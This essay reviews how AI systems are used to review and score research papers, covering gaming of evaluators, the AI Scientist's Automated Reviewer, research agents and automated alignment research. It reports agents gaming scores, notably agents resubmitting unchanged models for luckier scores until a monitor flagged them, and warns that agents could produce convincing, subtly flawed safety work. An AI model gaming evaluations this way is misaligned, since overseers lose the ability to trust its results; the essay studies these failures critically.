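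Hullman shares the concern about gaming but thinks a reviewer that can't be gamed is the wrong goal. Any score that affects decisions gives authors a target, and she cites Holmstrom and Milgrom to argue that authors will shift effort towards whatever a system rewards. She also doesn't think any fixed list of detectable features amounts to scientific quality. She would therefore treat an AI reviewer as a policy whose benefits and drawbacks researchers can dispute.

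The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and both could be right. Baumann and colleagues require only that manipulation not be trivial, which organisers can test with harmlessly reworded copies of papers. Hullman denies that any system can resist gaming "in the strong sense".

But an evaluator could pass the rewording test and still cause the harm described in the two-task example, where every check was genuine and the score counted them correctly. Hullman's approach handles this better because it asks developers to predict how authors will adapt. Her minimum standard has seven entries, and the table fills them in for an evaluator that gives the single-run paper one point out of three for rigour, using the earlier checklist of repeated runs, reported spread and equally careful tuning.

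| Entry | For the single-run paper |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether the new method raises average accuracy on the three benchmarks |
| Signal | The checklist score, here 1 out of 3 |
| Decision | Send papers with 0 or 1 to a statistician, who may ask for more runs |
| Assumption that links signal and target | Gains in papers with high scores are real more often than gains in papers with low scores |
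| Failure cases | A gain so large that one run is enough; leaked test questions, which inflate every run |
| How people may misread it | The statistician takes 1 out of 3 as a one-in-three chance that the gain is real |
| How authors may adapt | They repeat cheap experiments many times and drop an expensive one that would test the claim harder |

The linking assumption needs the most evidence. Organisers could test it by repeating the experiments in, say, 50 papers that scored 3 and 50 that scored 0 or 1. The same failure cases would harm authors much more if the conference rejected low-scoring papers instead of sending them to a statistician.

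Hullman doesn't accept human oversight as a substitute for this work. If developers can't explain how to use a flag, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to know, and people short of time tend to rely on whatever a system shows them. She wants conferences to train reviewers with examples of good papers the system wrongly flags and bad ones it misses.

However, her standard has no rule for when an evaluator should not be deployed. Developers could fill in all seven entries honestly, describe a terrible evaluator and deploy it anyway. Baumann and colleagues' conditions would prevent this, so it would be sensible for organisers to require both.

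### The case for using AI reviews now

Waiting also has drawbacks. Hullman describes a spiral in which overloaded reviewers become less reliable, this encourages authors to submit more weak papers, and the extra papers overload reviewers further. Organisers also have some evidence that AI reviews help, including the AAAI-26 survey, in which respondents preferred them on most criteria.

Baumann and colleagues mention two other trials. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, and 27 per cent of those who received it updated their reviews. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an assistant for its author checklist and found it helpful but possible to game. However, 56 per cent of ICLR 2025 reviewers surveyed did not support official AI-generated reviews.

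Better evidence may come from NeurIPS 2026, which randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI help, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, the reviewer had.

An AI review can also help authors if acting on it improves the paper. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested this by having an AI agent, in place of the authors, revise 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers over five rounds. The agent changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the text. An AI reviewer scored each version without seeing earlier ones. The scores rose more when the agent was guided by the AI reviewer's reviews than when it followed the same fixed instructions every round.

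The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the execution of the research, but only 2 of 18 in the ideas. The second figure is low partly because the agent had to record a concern as unresolved if fixing it would change a paper's central contribution.

The same reviewer guided and scored the revisions, so Vats and colleagues also had a separate system, Stanford Reviewer, score the versions that began with the original human reviews. Its scores rose too, but a second AI system is not a fully independent check.

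In most of these trials, people could ignore the AI's advice, so the results are much stronger evidence for offering that advice than for letting a score reject a paper.

### Scores that select and train

When AI agents write papers, their developers can also use scores to choose which papers to keep, or to train the agents. Vats and colleagues describe a system called CycleResearcher, whose developers used an AI reviewer's scores to build preference pairs. Each pair marks one output as better than another, and training on these pairs makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the better one.

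Even without training, selecting papers by score can favour the wrong quality. If developers keep the best of 100 papers according to the score 0.8 × support + 0.6 × fluency, the winner's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. On average, its support will be 2.0 standard deviations above the mean and its fluency 1.5. Training a model on the score may favour fluency even more, since the model can probably improve its prose more easily than its evidence.

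AI evaluators also seem to favour AI writing. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), every reviewer model gave AI-written papers higher average scores than human-written ones. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote a missing section of a good paper, and standard AI judges preferred the sections by GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8 to the human experts' originals. Training on those judgements would have pushed models further from expert writing. Rubrics tuned on expert-written sections reversed the preference on new papers. This is promising, but the rubrics may reward signs of human authorship instead of good writing, and a model trained on them could learn to imitate those signs.

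The best-known system with a built-in evaluator is the AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers. Its Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and bases its decision on them. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) used the reviewer to compare versions of the system and concluded that newer underlying models write better papers. They describe the reviewer as on a par with humans. The table compares its decisions on ICLR papers from 2025 with the agreement between human committees at NeurIPS 2021.

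| | Human committees | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers have the same balanced accuracy, but the Automated Reviewer accepts more bad papers and humans reject more good ones. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers and 100 deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the others, so only 15 per cent of the papers it accepted would be good. Human reviewers would accept 201 papers, of which 48 (24 per cent) would be good. Both sets of rates come from conference submissions, and the Automated Reviewer could do worse on AI-written papers if it is biased towards them.

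Equal leniency toward all the papers wouldn't explain why those from newer models scored higher, but more fluent prose could. The trend is therefore weaker evidence of better research than if human experts had judged the papers.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) also cautions that *The AI Scientist* (2024), which presented the first version of the system, relied on its own automated reviewer when it reported papers crossing an acceptance threshold. Yamada and colleagues later submitted three papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One averaged 6.33, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. However, the workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, and the team had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The team itself judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

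### Judges who know the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used much better-informed judges. They took the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original submissions to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and extra money for computing. The agents handled nearly all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

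One agent tried several ways of detecting when a model's input data had changed. When these failed, it concluded that no signal inside the model would work, which a human judge called "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made much the same objection, and the AI reviewers generally found many of the faults that the experts did. But they listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

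The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It was right about these two papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right too, so Kirgis and colleagues say they can't establish its accuracy. An outside tool, apparently the same Stanford system that checked the AppliedScientist revisions, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

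The human judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The study covered only two papers, too few to establish how often agents fail. Developers would also struggle to train a system on such grades, because each one takes days of work by someone who has already spent months on the same problem.

### Outcomes instead of opinions

Some research has results that a program can measure, so developers don't need an opinion about the paper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce faults in small language models, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents wrote a short paper about each method, but the score came from the trained model. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

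share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The total score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well while neglecting one of them.

Chen and colleagues also measured things the agents weren't trying to improve. The evaluator disqualified a method if the model became significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and had another AI system test the models in conversations of up to five turns. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which fits the two-task argument.

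In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel enough. With this filter, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for giving in to users and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the conversation tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on giving in to users. One run for each fault is too few to show that novelty scores are useless, but these results give no reason to treat a higher score as a better result.

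Agents can also game measured outcomes. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Even without cheating, the best of about 150 noisy scores will be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. The hidden benchmark and the conversation tests guard against this, because a lucky score on one test is unlikely to recur on another.

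The approach needs a benchmark that measures what matters, and much research has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes important tasks that people can't easily check. Agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then be wrongly confident that a system was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research.
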